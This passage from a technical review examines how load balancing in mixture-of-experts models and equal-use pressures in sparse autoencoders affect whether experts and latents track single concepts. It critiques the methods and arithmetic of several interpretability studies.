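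In the audited models, the selected experts had fairly even weights, so this loophole explains less than the choice of tokens does. A layer can meet its balancing target over all the training data and still send the last token of every exam question to the same few experts. Finding a committee at that position is therefore not evidence that balancing conflicts with what the router would otherwise learn.

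Direct comparisons of performance are more relevant to the claim about efficiency. Hou and Yurtsever found almost no difference in performance with and without balancing, but their models were small and their final data was all code, so balancing might still reduce performance in larger models or on other data. Wang and colleagues have identified a plausible way this could happen but have not measured a reduction.

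### Shared experts

There is a simple reason to think that strict balancing makes common computations expensive. Under equal use, no expert can process more than a fraction $k/n$ of the tokens. A computation that every token needs must then exist in at least

$$\frac{n}{k}$$

experts, because fewer could not cover all the tokens. For a layer that selects 6 of 64, this means at least 11 copies. Each copy uses up parameters that could have held something more specific, and each makes the expert harder to describe.

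DeepSeek's models deal with this by adding shared experts, which bypass the router:

$$y=\sum_{j\in\text{shared}}E_j(x)+\sum_{i\in S(x)}g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

The shared experts can learn what is useful for all tokens, so there is less need for the routed experts to duplicate it. Balancing then applies only to the routed experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs two shared and six routed experts on each token, and the shared experts add computation even when the token doesn't benefit from them.

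A shared expert is active on every token by design, so researchers can't learn anything about the input from its being active. To interpret it, they have to study what it computes. The hope is that shared experts make the routed experts more informative, but the committee study offers little support for this. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the same overlap between domains as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts. Wang and colleagues infer that shared experts do not fully remove the tendency to centralise. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and the overlap was measured on the last tokens of exam questions. A fairer test would be to train the same model with and without shared experts and compare the routing on all tokens.

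An SAE could similarly reserve part of its dictionary for dense subspaces, as Sun and colleagues suggest. The sparse latents would then no longer have to represent signals that are present almost everywhere, and the reserved part would not have to be sparse.

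## Overcrowded units, which carry several concepts

We can't infer how many concepts a unit carries from how often it fires. Suppose one latent fires on 40% of tokens but is monosemantic, because it tracks only how far each token is from the start of the text, much like the position latents that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents. Another fires on only 1 token in 10,000 but is overcrowded, because it fires half the time on chess notation and half the time on bread recipes. A penalty on dense latents would suppress the position latent but not the overcrowded one.

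Overcrowding can affect a latent's encoder direction or its decoder direction. The encoder may make the latent fire for several concepts, as in the chess-and-bread example. Or the latent may fire for only one concept while its decoder writes several, and nobody would notice this by reading the texts on which it fires.

### When too few latents may fire

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active latents for an SAE, and that with fewer, latents mix concepts. Many researchers instead treat the number as a trade-off: fewer active latents give a simpler description but a worse reconstruction.

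Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest test uses artificial activations with five perpendicular features. Each feature is present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. One of them, $f_0$, tends to appear with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an average of 2 active latents learned all five features exactly. They then started another SAE at this solution but limited it to 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of $f_0$. When $f_0$ tended to be absent where the others were present, these latents gained a *negative* component of $f_0$.

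In real text, most pairs of concepts rarely appear together, so negative components could be very common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a small negative "Harry Potter" component.

The SAE mixes features because doing so lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger test with 50 features, about 11 were present on average, but the SAE could use only 5 latents at a time. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is below the true number of features present, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so a better starting point would not help. The common practice of comparing SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity can therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

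Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct with 18 active, whereas with 5 every latent was affected. The damage from allowing too few was also hard to undo. An SAE that started with 2 active latents and gradually moved up to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end, while one that started with 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features.

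Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the evidence there has to be indirect. Two latents that have both absorbed some of the same feature will point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|.$$

On the artificial data with 50 features, this measure was lowest at the true number of active features, 11. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it was lowest at roughly the number of active latents where small sets of latents best predicted human labels across more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the paper estimates the correct number at about 200 to 250 active latents, while most public SAEs have fewer than 100.

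This is good evidence that very low numbers of active latents harm the latents, but weaker evidence that a single number is correct. At 750 active latents, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so the best number may differ between latents. Prediction could also improve partly because a latent that fires more often misses fewer examples of its concept.

If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, reducing overcrowding can mean making latents fire *more* often. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, increasing the number of active latents from 50 to 200 raises the average density from about 0.15% to 0.6%. But this has a limit, as the GPT-2 SAEs with 512 active latents had many dense latents and seemed less interpretable.

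### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents in total has a similar problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call it *hedging* when a feature has no latent of its own and the SAE mixes part of it into the latents of correlated features.

They start with two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE with only one latent. A short calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that the latent fires with strength 1 exactly when $f_1$ is present. The SAE then has only two possible outputs: the bias alone, or the bias plus the latent's decoder direction. Squared error is lowest when each output equals the average of the activations it stands for. Along the direction of $f_2$, the bias and the decoder should therefore have the components

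$$b = P(f_2\mid \text{no } f_1), \qquad d = P(f_2\mid f_1)-P(f_2\mid \text{no } f_1).$$

If the features are independent, $d$ is zero and the latent contains none of $f_2$. The latent should include some of $f_2$ if $f_2$ is more common when $f_1$ is present, and a negative amount if it is less common.

The trained SAEs followed this pattern. With independent features and $f_2$ present 20% of the time, the latent represented only $f_1$, and the bias contained 0.2 of $f_2$. When $f_2$ could appear only alongside $f_1$, and did so 20% of the time, the latent contained about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$. That is slightly more than the predicted 0.2, probably because the encoder also responded to $f_2$, which made the latent fire more strongly when $f_2$ was present.

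A stronger sparsity penalty prevented hedging only when the features were positively correlated but $f_2$ could also appear alone. In that case, a mixed latent also fires when $f_2$ appears alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. When $f_2$ never appears alone, or when the latent contains a negative amount of $f_2$, mixing causes no extra firing, so the penalty has no effect on mixing.

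To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, then added 64 new latents to each and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder should change along the new latent's direction. The old latents did change more along the new directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it stayed above zero at every size. Random directions are a lenient comparison, though, because latents tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary. Even unrelated changes during training may therefore line up better with other latents than with random directions.

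In an example that is easier to interpret, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to respond to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages mainly use to link to CSS files. Before the change, the "rel" latent seems to have added a little of the "CSS" direction to the SAE's output whenever it fired.

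Hedging is also a reason to expect dead latents to make the live ones more overcrowded, though the measurements on ESM3 were inconclusive on this point. An SAE with 8,192 latents of which only 1,400 are alive is effectively a small dictionary, and hedging is greatest in small dictionaries.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes two other effects more common. One is *splitting*, in which a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several more specific ones in a larger SAE. For example, latents for algebra and geometry may replace a single latent for mathematics. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Neither latent is overcrowded, and together they identify the letter well.

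A more serious problem is *absorption*, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some examples and a more specific latent fires instead. The same study found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on the word "short". Another latent fires on "short" and contains a small component of the direction for "starts with S". This component is about a fifth as large as in the main S latent, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent severely reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, while removing everything in it except the S component made no significant difference.

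Absorption makes the SAE sparser without making reconstruction worse. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Two separate latents would each fire with strength 1, so the L1 penalty would be proportional to 2. A single latent that points midway between them can produce the same vector with strength $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. In a TopK SAE, it also leaves room for another latent to fire. The general "starts with S" latent then must not fire on "short", because otherwise the SAE would add "starts with S" twice.

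Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general latent does not fire at all and one other latent clearly takes over. The general latent often still fires weakly, so *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a more flexible measure.

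| Effect | What drives it | Dictionary size at which it is worse | Several concepts in one latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | More latents available for detail | Larger | No, one concept has several latents |
| Absorption | Pressure to be sparse | Larger | Yes, the specific latent also writes the general concept |
| Hedging | Pressure to reconstruct well | Smaller | Yes, in both the encoder and the decoder |

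Absorption combines concepts that belong together (every "short" starts with S), so it does not produce a latent that is overcrowded in the strict sense of carrying several *unrelated* concepts. Hedging can produce one, because even a tendency not to appear together is enough for it to mix two features.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their inner parts have to reconstruct the input without the more specific latents. But those inner parts are small dictionaries, so they hedge more. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. The hedging study therefore tried to balance the two errors by giving the inner parts less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner part made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs that gave each part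 about 75% of the weight of the next larger one outperformed both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs in several tests. But no single weight can cancel both errors for every latent.

### Superposition in small artificial experts

An expert contains many neurons, so overcrowding can occur at two levels. A single neuron may respond to several concepts, or the whole expert may handle several kinds of input. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) adapted the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to study superposition inside experts.

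Each network had to compress 100 features and then reconstruct them. The ordinary network had 20 hidden dimensions. The others divided the same 20 dimensions among 4 experts of 5, 10 experts of 2 or 20 experts of 1, with 1, 2 and 5 experts active at a time. Chaudhari and colleagues estimated the number of features stored per dimension as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|_F^2}{m},$$

where $W^e$ is the weight matrix of expert $e$, $m$ is its number of hidden dimensions and $p_e$ measures how much the network uses it. A fully stored feature adds about 1 to $\|W^e\|_F^2$, so a value above 1 means that features have to overlap. The ordinary network had the highest value, and it fell as the experts became smaller and more numerous.

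This makes sense, because features in different experts don't have to share the same dimensions. But the features also overlapped less because the experts stored fewer of them. The ordinary network reconstructed the input better at every level of sparsity. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

The size of the trend is also uncertain, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the network uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight. The factor $1/k$ corrects for the probabilities summing to $k$. But the routing weights already sum to 1, so applying the same factor to them would lower the result for networks with more active experts, which here are also the networks with more experts.

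We also can't attribute the reduced overlap to load balancing or to its absence, because the paper says both that these experiments included the usual load-balancing loss and that they deliberately left it out. A later set of experiments did use the loss, yet the paper's list of limitations says that no experiments used it.

A further experiment shows that an expert's load is a poor guide to what it stores. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with 10 experts each and set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with its own group of features. Experts that stored one feature without much overlap received 10.0% of inputs on average, and those that stored four received 9.95%. When those features were present, however, the average share rose to 24% for experts with one and 70% for experts with four. Only eight experts stored four such features, but the pattern was consistent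 from one to five.

### Neurons in the experts of language models

Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little. Features can be perpendicular and still each involve several neurons, so these results do not show that single neurons are easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested neurons directly in six mixture-of-experts language models and six ordinary ones.

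The researchers chose 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions, function calls in code and words with a leading capital. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. In each layer or expert, they picked the $k$ neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough for a high $F_1$ score, the concept is not spread over many neurons. For each concept, they reported the score from the best layer in the ordinary models and from the best expert in the mixture-of-experts models.

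The experts scored higher than the ordinary models in all four categories of concepts, and the gap was largest when the classifier could use only one neuron. With one neuron, the experts often had nearly perfect scores, while the ordinary models scored poorly on many concepts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also scored higher than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model that uses all 7 billion, so total size does not explain the difference. Scores tended to be higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128.

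Part of this advantage may come from choosing the best of so many experts. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its layers, whereas OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from. Each expert is also tested on fewer tokens, because Herbst and colleagues kept only those that the router sends to it. An average expert receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens, or 625, and a quarter of those, about 156, form its test set. If every classifier had a true score near 0.8, the best of the 1,024 experts would score around 0.1 too high by luck alone, compared with about 0.02 for the best of the 32 layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens. This estimate assumes that the researchers chose the best expert by its test score, and they do not mention separate data for the choice.

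Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between a poor score and a nearly perfect one, but it could explain much of the trend across models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts with about 78 test tokens each, while Mixtral has 256 with about 312 each. The models also differ in training data and expert size.

Keeping only the tokens that reach the expert is a reasonable way to study what a neuron does when it runs. If a neuron would respond to both closing brackets and Korean names, but the router never sends Korean names to its expert, the second response has no effect on the model. The method has a more serious problem when the neuron is compared with one in an ordinary model. The expert's neuron has an easier task, because the router has already filtered out some of the tokens that an ordinary neuron would have to distinguish from the concept.

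The filtering can also make a useless neuron look good. Suppose an expert receives 60% of the examples of a concept but only 5% of the other tokens. If the test set has 2,500 of each, the expert gets 1,500 examples and 125 non-examples. Labelling every one of these tokens as an example then gives an $F_1$ score of 0.96 without using the neuron. If we count the 1,000 examples that went to other experts as misses, the score falls to 0.73. Herbst and colleagues do not mention rebalancing the data after filtering, and choosing the best expert would favour cases like this. A fairer comparison would test on all 5,000 tokens and treat a neuron as inactive whenever the router does not select its expert.

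Even then, high scores would not rule out overcrowding. A neuron that responds to both LaTeX fractions and something rare, such as chess notation, could still score well on a test for fractions, because the test may contain no chess. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that, for most of these concepts, at least one expert or its router separates the concept well, but it does not show that a typical neuron in an expert carries only one concept.

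### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe experts as a whole. They processed 2 million tokens in sequences of 32 and looked for the places where an expert had the largest effect on the model's internal state. Since an expert's contribution is its output times its routing weight, they scored each sequence $s$ by

$$\max_{x\in s}\; g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|.$$

The researchers gave a language model 20 high-scoring sequences for an expert, along with the next tokens that the expert made more likely, and the model wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to tell 10 other high-scoring sequences from 10 that belonged to other experts. The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of two other models. Most labels had an $F_1$ score above 0.8.

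The labels describe narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes the terminology of role-playing games. In another test, of 30 OLMoE experts, a language model used each label to write prompts in which the expert should promote a particular word. The expert was usually among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this result shows little more than that the router selected the expert.

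On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80% of cases. If it chose at random and used all experts equally, it would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time, so the evidence of specialisation comes mainly from how reliably the router selected the expert on the matching prompts.

A more important limitation is that the labels come from the strongest 40 of about 62,500 sequences. The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into". Herbst and colleagues compared the mix of tokens that each expert receives with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). At the finest level of detail, the role-playing expert scored only 0.10 and the bracket-closing expert 0.07. The mixes of tokens that they promote scored 0.42 and 0.35, so these experts have distinctive outputs but receive a fairly ordinary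 mix of tokens.

One of the labels that failed described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations. This fits the 11 of its 20 sequences that contained "i.e.", but the expert also helped complete "Answers", "jungle", "Nissen" and web addresses. One could call it overcrowded, or describe it as having the single task of completing whatever a short fragment begins. A list of examples does not settle which description is better.

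By contrast, Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router select an expert, and found that mostly unrelated categories share the same one. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE latents that best predict its selection, and they grouped all the latents by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 latents should all fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 16.6 for latents chosen at random.

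They suggest that the usual argument for superposition applies to experts too, because concepts that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, and that load balancing may make this sharing more likely. Experts that carry many concepts can still be partly predictable. Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions that combine several latents, and for GPT-OSS-20B these scored 0.49 at predicting when the router selects an expert, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on token statistics.

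The two sets of findings are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues label an expert by its strongest effects, while Lasy and colleagues look at everything that helps predict its selection. The router may select an expert for a dozen unrelated reasons even if the expert's largest effects all involve closing brackets. Testing the labels on a random sample of the tokens routed to each expert would show how much of what the expert does is missing from its label.

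## What equal use demands of a unit's meaning

Lasy and colleagues suggest that load balancing may make unrelated concepts more likely to share an expert. A short argument explains why it might, and the argument covers latents as well as experts:

1. Some concepts occur far more often than others.
2. A unit that tracks exactly one concept is active as often as that concept occurs.
3. Equal use makes every unit active equally often.
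4. Therefore the units can't match the concepts one to one.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, since a few tokens are extremely frequent in natural language while most are rare (*CRAFT*, 2026). Step 2 relies on a definition like the one in *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, where a feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Without balancing, latents are used very unequally. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), the median latent fired on 0.24% to 1.1% of tokens, depending on the kind of SAE, while some latents fired on more than 10%.

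The argument is valid, but it only rules out a one-to-one match. Units can still be monosemantic if several of them share a concept. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) makes the stronger claim that balancing hinders specialisation, because the penalty $\sum_i \bar p_i^2$, where $\bar p_i$ is the average routing probability of expert $i$, is smallest when all the averages are equal. But equal averages are compatible with perfect specialisation, for example if three subjects are equally common and each has its own expert. Balancing can reduce specialisation in practice, as Hou and Yurtsever found when they increased its strength, but the formula alone does not imply this. Whether balancing reduces specialisation depends on how well the frequencies of the concepts fit the quotas of the units.

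### Three subjects and three experts

Suppose that 60% of tokens are code, 30% are prose and 10% are mathematics, and that the router sends each token to one expert. With three equally loaded experts, each must take a third of all tokens. Code is too common for one expert, so at least two must share it. Prose and mathematics are each too rare to fill an expert, so any expert that takes either must also take something else. The purest possible arrangement is:

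| Expert | Code | Prose | Mathematics | Largest subject's share of the expert's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 26.7% | 0 | 6.7% | 80% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 3.3% | 90% |

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, call the average of the last column *routing purity*. Here it is 90%. No expert handles mainly mathematics, and mathematics tokens are a minority in the two experts that receive them. If one expert took all the mathematics, 70% of its tokens would still come from other subjects, and average purity could be at most 87%.

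With ten experts, the quota is 10% of tokens each. Six experts can take only code, three only prose and one only mathematics, so purity is again 100%. But code is now split among six experts, so anyone who wants to detect it from the routing has to check all six.

Most cases don't divide this neatly, but only a limited number of experts have to mix subjects. If we sort the tokens by subject and cut them into $n$ equal blocks, one per expert, the only mixed blocks are those that straddle a boundary between subjects. $D$ subjects have $D-1$ boundaries, so with our three subjects, at most two of the 64 experts have to mix them.

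This makes broad subjects a small problem for a large layer. Falke and colleagues avoided the problem by training on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages, so that 32 experts, with four active per token, could form eight groups of four that each served one language. They saw the same general patterns with seven languages, which leaves about 4.6 experts per language. But at most 6 of the 32 experts have to serve more than one language in that case, so this was a mild test of unequal frequencies.

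The problem is greater for narrow concepts, which outnumber the experts. A concept found in fewer than $1/n$ of the tokens cannot fill an expert, so it has to share one with other concepts. There is indirect evidence that trained routers group tokens in a way that fits their frequencies. *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations* (2026) compared real text with tokens drawn uniformly at random and from a Zipf distribution, in which the most common 1% of the vocabulary supplied about 62% of the tokens. Real text produced the most even loads and the Zipf tokens produced the least even, although real word frequencies also follow a Zipf curve. The paper's explanation is that routing depends heavily on token identity, but real text also has the sequence structure the router was trained on. So skewed word frequencies do not have to produce skewed loads. The measurement does not show whether the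 words that share an expert have anything in common.

### The same arithmetic for a dictionary

In an SAE with 64 of 16,384 latents active, equal use means that each latent fires on 0.39% of tokens. A concept present on 30% of tokens would need

$$\frac{0.30}{64/16{,}384} \approx 77$$

latents, even if only one of them fired at a time. A concept present on 0.01% of tokens could fill only a small part of one latent, which would need about 39 such concepts to reach its quota.

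Weaker constraints require much less. A ceiling of 10% would split the common concept among three latents instead of 77. A floor of one activation per 10 million tokens would let the rare concept keep its own latent, since the concept occurs about a thousand times in that many tokens.

Common concepts can deserve several latents even without balancing. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats SAE training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature $i$, with the aim of minimising

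$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is the feature's frequency, $L_i(n_i)$ is the error on that feature when it has $n_i$ latents, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. If the feature is a single direction with varying positive strength, one latent captures it, and more latents achieve nothing however common it is. If it has a richer structure, more latents keep reducing the error. Suppose the error falls as $n_i^{-\alpha}$, with the same constant for every feature. Setting the marginal benefits equal gives

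$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a feature that is 100 times as common should get 10 times as many latents. Equal use would give it 100 times as many, if each occurrence activates the same number of latents. Like the reconstruction loss, equal use therefore favors giving more latents to more common features of this kind, but it gives them too many.

Rare concepts can also lack a latent of their own when nothing forces them to share one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for the latent that best matched "purple underparts" in a set of bird photographs. None of the four images retrieved for that latent showed purple underparts, and the paper gives the small number of examples as the reason. We therefore can't attribute every missing rare concept to balancing.

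### When several units are active at once

The three-expert example allowed only one expert per token. If the router selects more, the *combination* of experts can identify a subject even when no single expert does. Take four experts, two per token, and the same mix of subjects:

| Subject | Pairs of experts that process it |
|---|---|
| Code (60%) | A and B (30%), C and D (30%) |
| Prose (30%) | A and C (15%), B and D (15%) |
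| Mathematics (10%) | A and D (5%), B and C (5%) |

Each of the four experts processes exactly half of all tokens, and a token's subject can always be inferred from the pair of experts that processes it. But the tokens that reach expert A are 60% code, 30% prose and 10% mathematics, the same as the data as a whole, so knowing only that A is active gives no information about the subject. The same is true of the other three. Routing can therefore carry a lot of information even when experts are used equally, but a researcher who labels experts one at a time would find none of it. Encoding information only in combinations of units suits SAEs poorly, because the purpose of a dictionary is that people can read its entries individually.

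Tokens that belong to no subject also make balancing easier. Falke and colleagues found that digits, punctuation and names appear in all the languages they used, and that routing every token by its language made the model worse. They got the best results by treating about half the tokens as generic and letting the router place them freely.

Suppose half of each subject's tokens in our example are generic. Code-specific tokens are then 30% of the total, prose-specific tokens 15% and mathematics-specific tokens 5%. Each of three experts can take one subject's specific tokens and fill the rest of its quota with generic ones. Purity is 100% if we count only the subject-specific tokens, as Falke and colleagues do. But 85% of the mathematics expert's tokens are generic, so "mathematics" would mislabel most of what it processes.

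### Whether a split follows the meaning

Latents that divide up a common concept can still be easy to understand. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each has a clear meaning, but none represents punctuation in general, which may be the category the model uses.

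Equal use also requires the parts of such a split to be equally common. Commas are much more frequent than question marks, so the comma latent would have to split again, while the question-mark latent might have to cover something else as well. Some common concepts have no natural parts. A latent that tracks distance from the start of the text could split into ranges, but the boundaries would depend on the quota rather than on anything in the model.

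### Equal use over which tokens, and measured how

The result also depends on the stretch of data over which loads must be equal. If they must be equal within every sequence and each sequence contains only one subject, all ten experts receive the same 60/30/10 mix of subjects, and purity falls from 100% to 60%. Balancing over a large mixed batch still allows each expert to handle a single subject.

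Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was trained with balancing over a large batch, fits this pattern. *TopoEP* (2026) measured its loads on mathematics alone and on code alone. In most layers, a small group of experts received several times an equal share.

Of the two reasons for balancing experts, speed and keeping experts alive, only speed requires nearly equal loads in every small batch. Falke and colleagues point out that an expert stays alive if it gets a useful training signal over the whole run. The distortion argument is much weaker against that requirement because it sets only a minimum.

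Balance over a whole corpus has a different drawback, since it ties each expert's role to the mix of the data. If our corpus changed to 30% code, 20% prose and 50% mathematics, the ten pure experts would have to split three, two and five, so three code experts and one prose expert would have to switch to mathematics even though code and prose themselves had not changed. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a shift of this kind when training moved to mathematical text. Experts with more than an equal share of that text tended to lose some of it, the others tended to gain, and the loads ended up close to equal in most layers. This suggests that a label written before the change could be wrong afterwards, although it does not show what the experts had learned.

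Equal use also depends on whether "use" means how often the router selects an expert or how much weight it gives the expert's output. When the router selects several experts per token, experts with equal loads can still have very unequal weights. An expert selected on a third of tokens might contribute substantially only on the 10% that are mathematics. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a balancing method that uses only the number of tokens each expert receives. Such a method does not prevent unequal weights.

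### A proof that balance and specialisation can coexist

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, propose a loss that pushes the activations of different experts on the same token towards right angles. To show that this is compatible with load balancing, they prove that a perfectly balanced division of the tokens always exists when each token goes to one expert. The proof takes a batch of $B$ tokens and any nonzero direction $a$, and proceeds as follows:

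1. Compute the position $u_i = a\cdot x_i$ of each token along the direction.
2. Sort the tokens by position.
3. Cut the sorted list into $E$ blocks of $B/E$ tokens, one for each expert.

The cuts correspond to parallel planes in the activation space, so each expert receives a convex region that doesn't overlap with any other. Hu and colleagues conclude that balancing and specialisation "need not be inherently in conflict".

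The claim is true, but its proof gives little reason to expect meaningful experts. The direction $a$ is arbitrary, so a cut can split a concept. Even if the direction put code first, then prose, then mathematics, the first of three equal blocks would contain only code, the second code and prose, and the third prose and mathematics. The proof also never uses the condition that the experts' activations be at right angles, and it covers only a single batch.

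It also does not show that a router could learn the division. The router in the paper scores each expert by a dot product with no offset, so every boundary between experts passes through the origin. The router therefore cannot reproduce several parallel cuts across the whole space, though it might still sort a particular batch the same way.

A second proof concerns a loss that rewards consistent paths from experts in one layer to experts in the next. Hu and colleagues show that assigning tokens to experts in rotation can minimize this loss while keeping the load perfectly balanced. With one expert per token, the first token might go to expert 1, the second to expert 2, and so on, so routing can fully satisfy both objectives without depending on the tokens' content.

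The ten-expert example better demonstrates that balance and specialisation can coexist, because its blocks follow the subjects. But it too shows only that a good arrangement exists, and training may not produce it.

### Training with a known answer

Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, tested what training finds on artificial data with a known structure. The data came from six well-separated clusters of points in ten dimensions, and each cluster had its own linear rule for predicting an output. They fitted a model with 16 linear experts, since extra experts make it more likely that every cluster has one nearby at the start. To encourage equal use, they added the penalty

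$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\rho\,\|\,\mathrm{Unif}_{16}) = \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bar\rho_i\log(16\,\bar\rho_i),$$

where $\bar\rho_i$ is the average share of the routing that expert $i$ receives. They measured how many experts the model effectively used by

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i^2},$$

which is 16 if all experts have equal shares and 1 if a single expert has everything. A run counted as successful if the fitted distribution was very close to the true one, with a divergence of at most 0.02 on new data. The true clusters were either equally common or skewed.

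| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Effective experts, equal clusters | Effective experts, skewed clusters | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.09 (true value 6) | 3.82 (true value 3.79) | 20 equal, 17 skewed |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | unchanged |
| 0.4 or more | higher still | higher still | 5 to 9 |

Without the load-balancing penalty, the model used almost exactly as many of its 16 experts as the data required, so it was correct for most of them to have little or no role. Keeping only about six experts left the model as accurate as before, whereas strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16 to stay as accurate.

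Equal use did harm even though the true clusters were equally common, because the penalty is lowest at 16 equal shares and the data has only six clusters. A good solution is still possible. Four clusters could have three identical experts each, and the other two clusters could have two each. Every expert would be pure and the fit would be exact. The shares would be 1/18 or 1/12, which gives $n_{\text{eff}} \approx 15.4$ and leaves a penalty of only about $0.017\lambda$.

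The best solution to the penalised problem can't have a higher total loss than this one. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the strongest setting, its divergence from the truth would therefore be at most about 0.017, which is within the limit for success if we ignore sampling error. So the failures seem to have occurred because training did not reach a good solution that existed. This agrees with Candocia and colleagues' more cautious conclusion that encouraging uniform use can reduce success within the training budget they tested.

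The experiment differs greatly from a language model because its experts are linear, all of them contribute to each prediction, and its penalty is not the standard auxiliary loss. It also provides no evidence about rare concepts, because the rarest skewed cluster was expected to supply only 0.01 of the 10,000 training points. The mild penalty did no measurable harm, so the result is evidence only against strong balancing.

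### When training drops the concept

In the examples so far, unequal concepts split or merge, but work on image recognition found that a network can also ignore them. Many networks that learn from unlabelled images have a loss term that stops them from giving every image the same output. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) showed that in several popular methods this term favours features that divide the images into equal-sized groups.

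In their simplest test, Assran and colleagues pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of each photograph. The ten kinds of photograph were equally common, but the most common digit appeared in about 20% of the images and the rarest in about 6%. A network trained to use its groups equally discarded the digit, so images it treated as similar had different digits. When the researchers changed the target to match the true frequencies of the digits, the network encoded them. A threefold difference in frequency was therefore enough to make the network discard a plainly visible concept.

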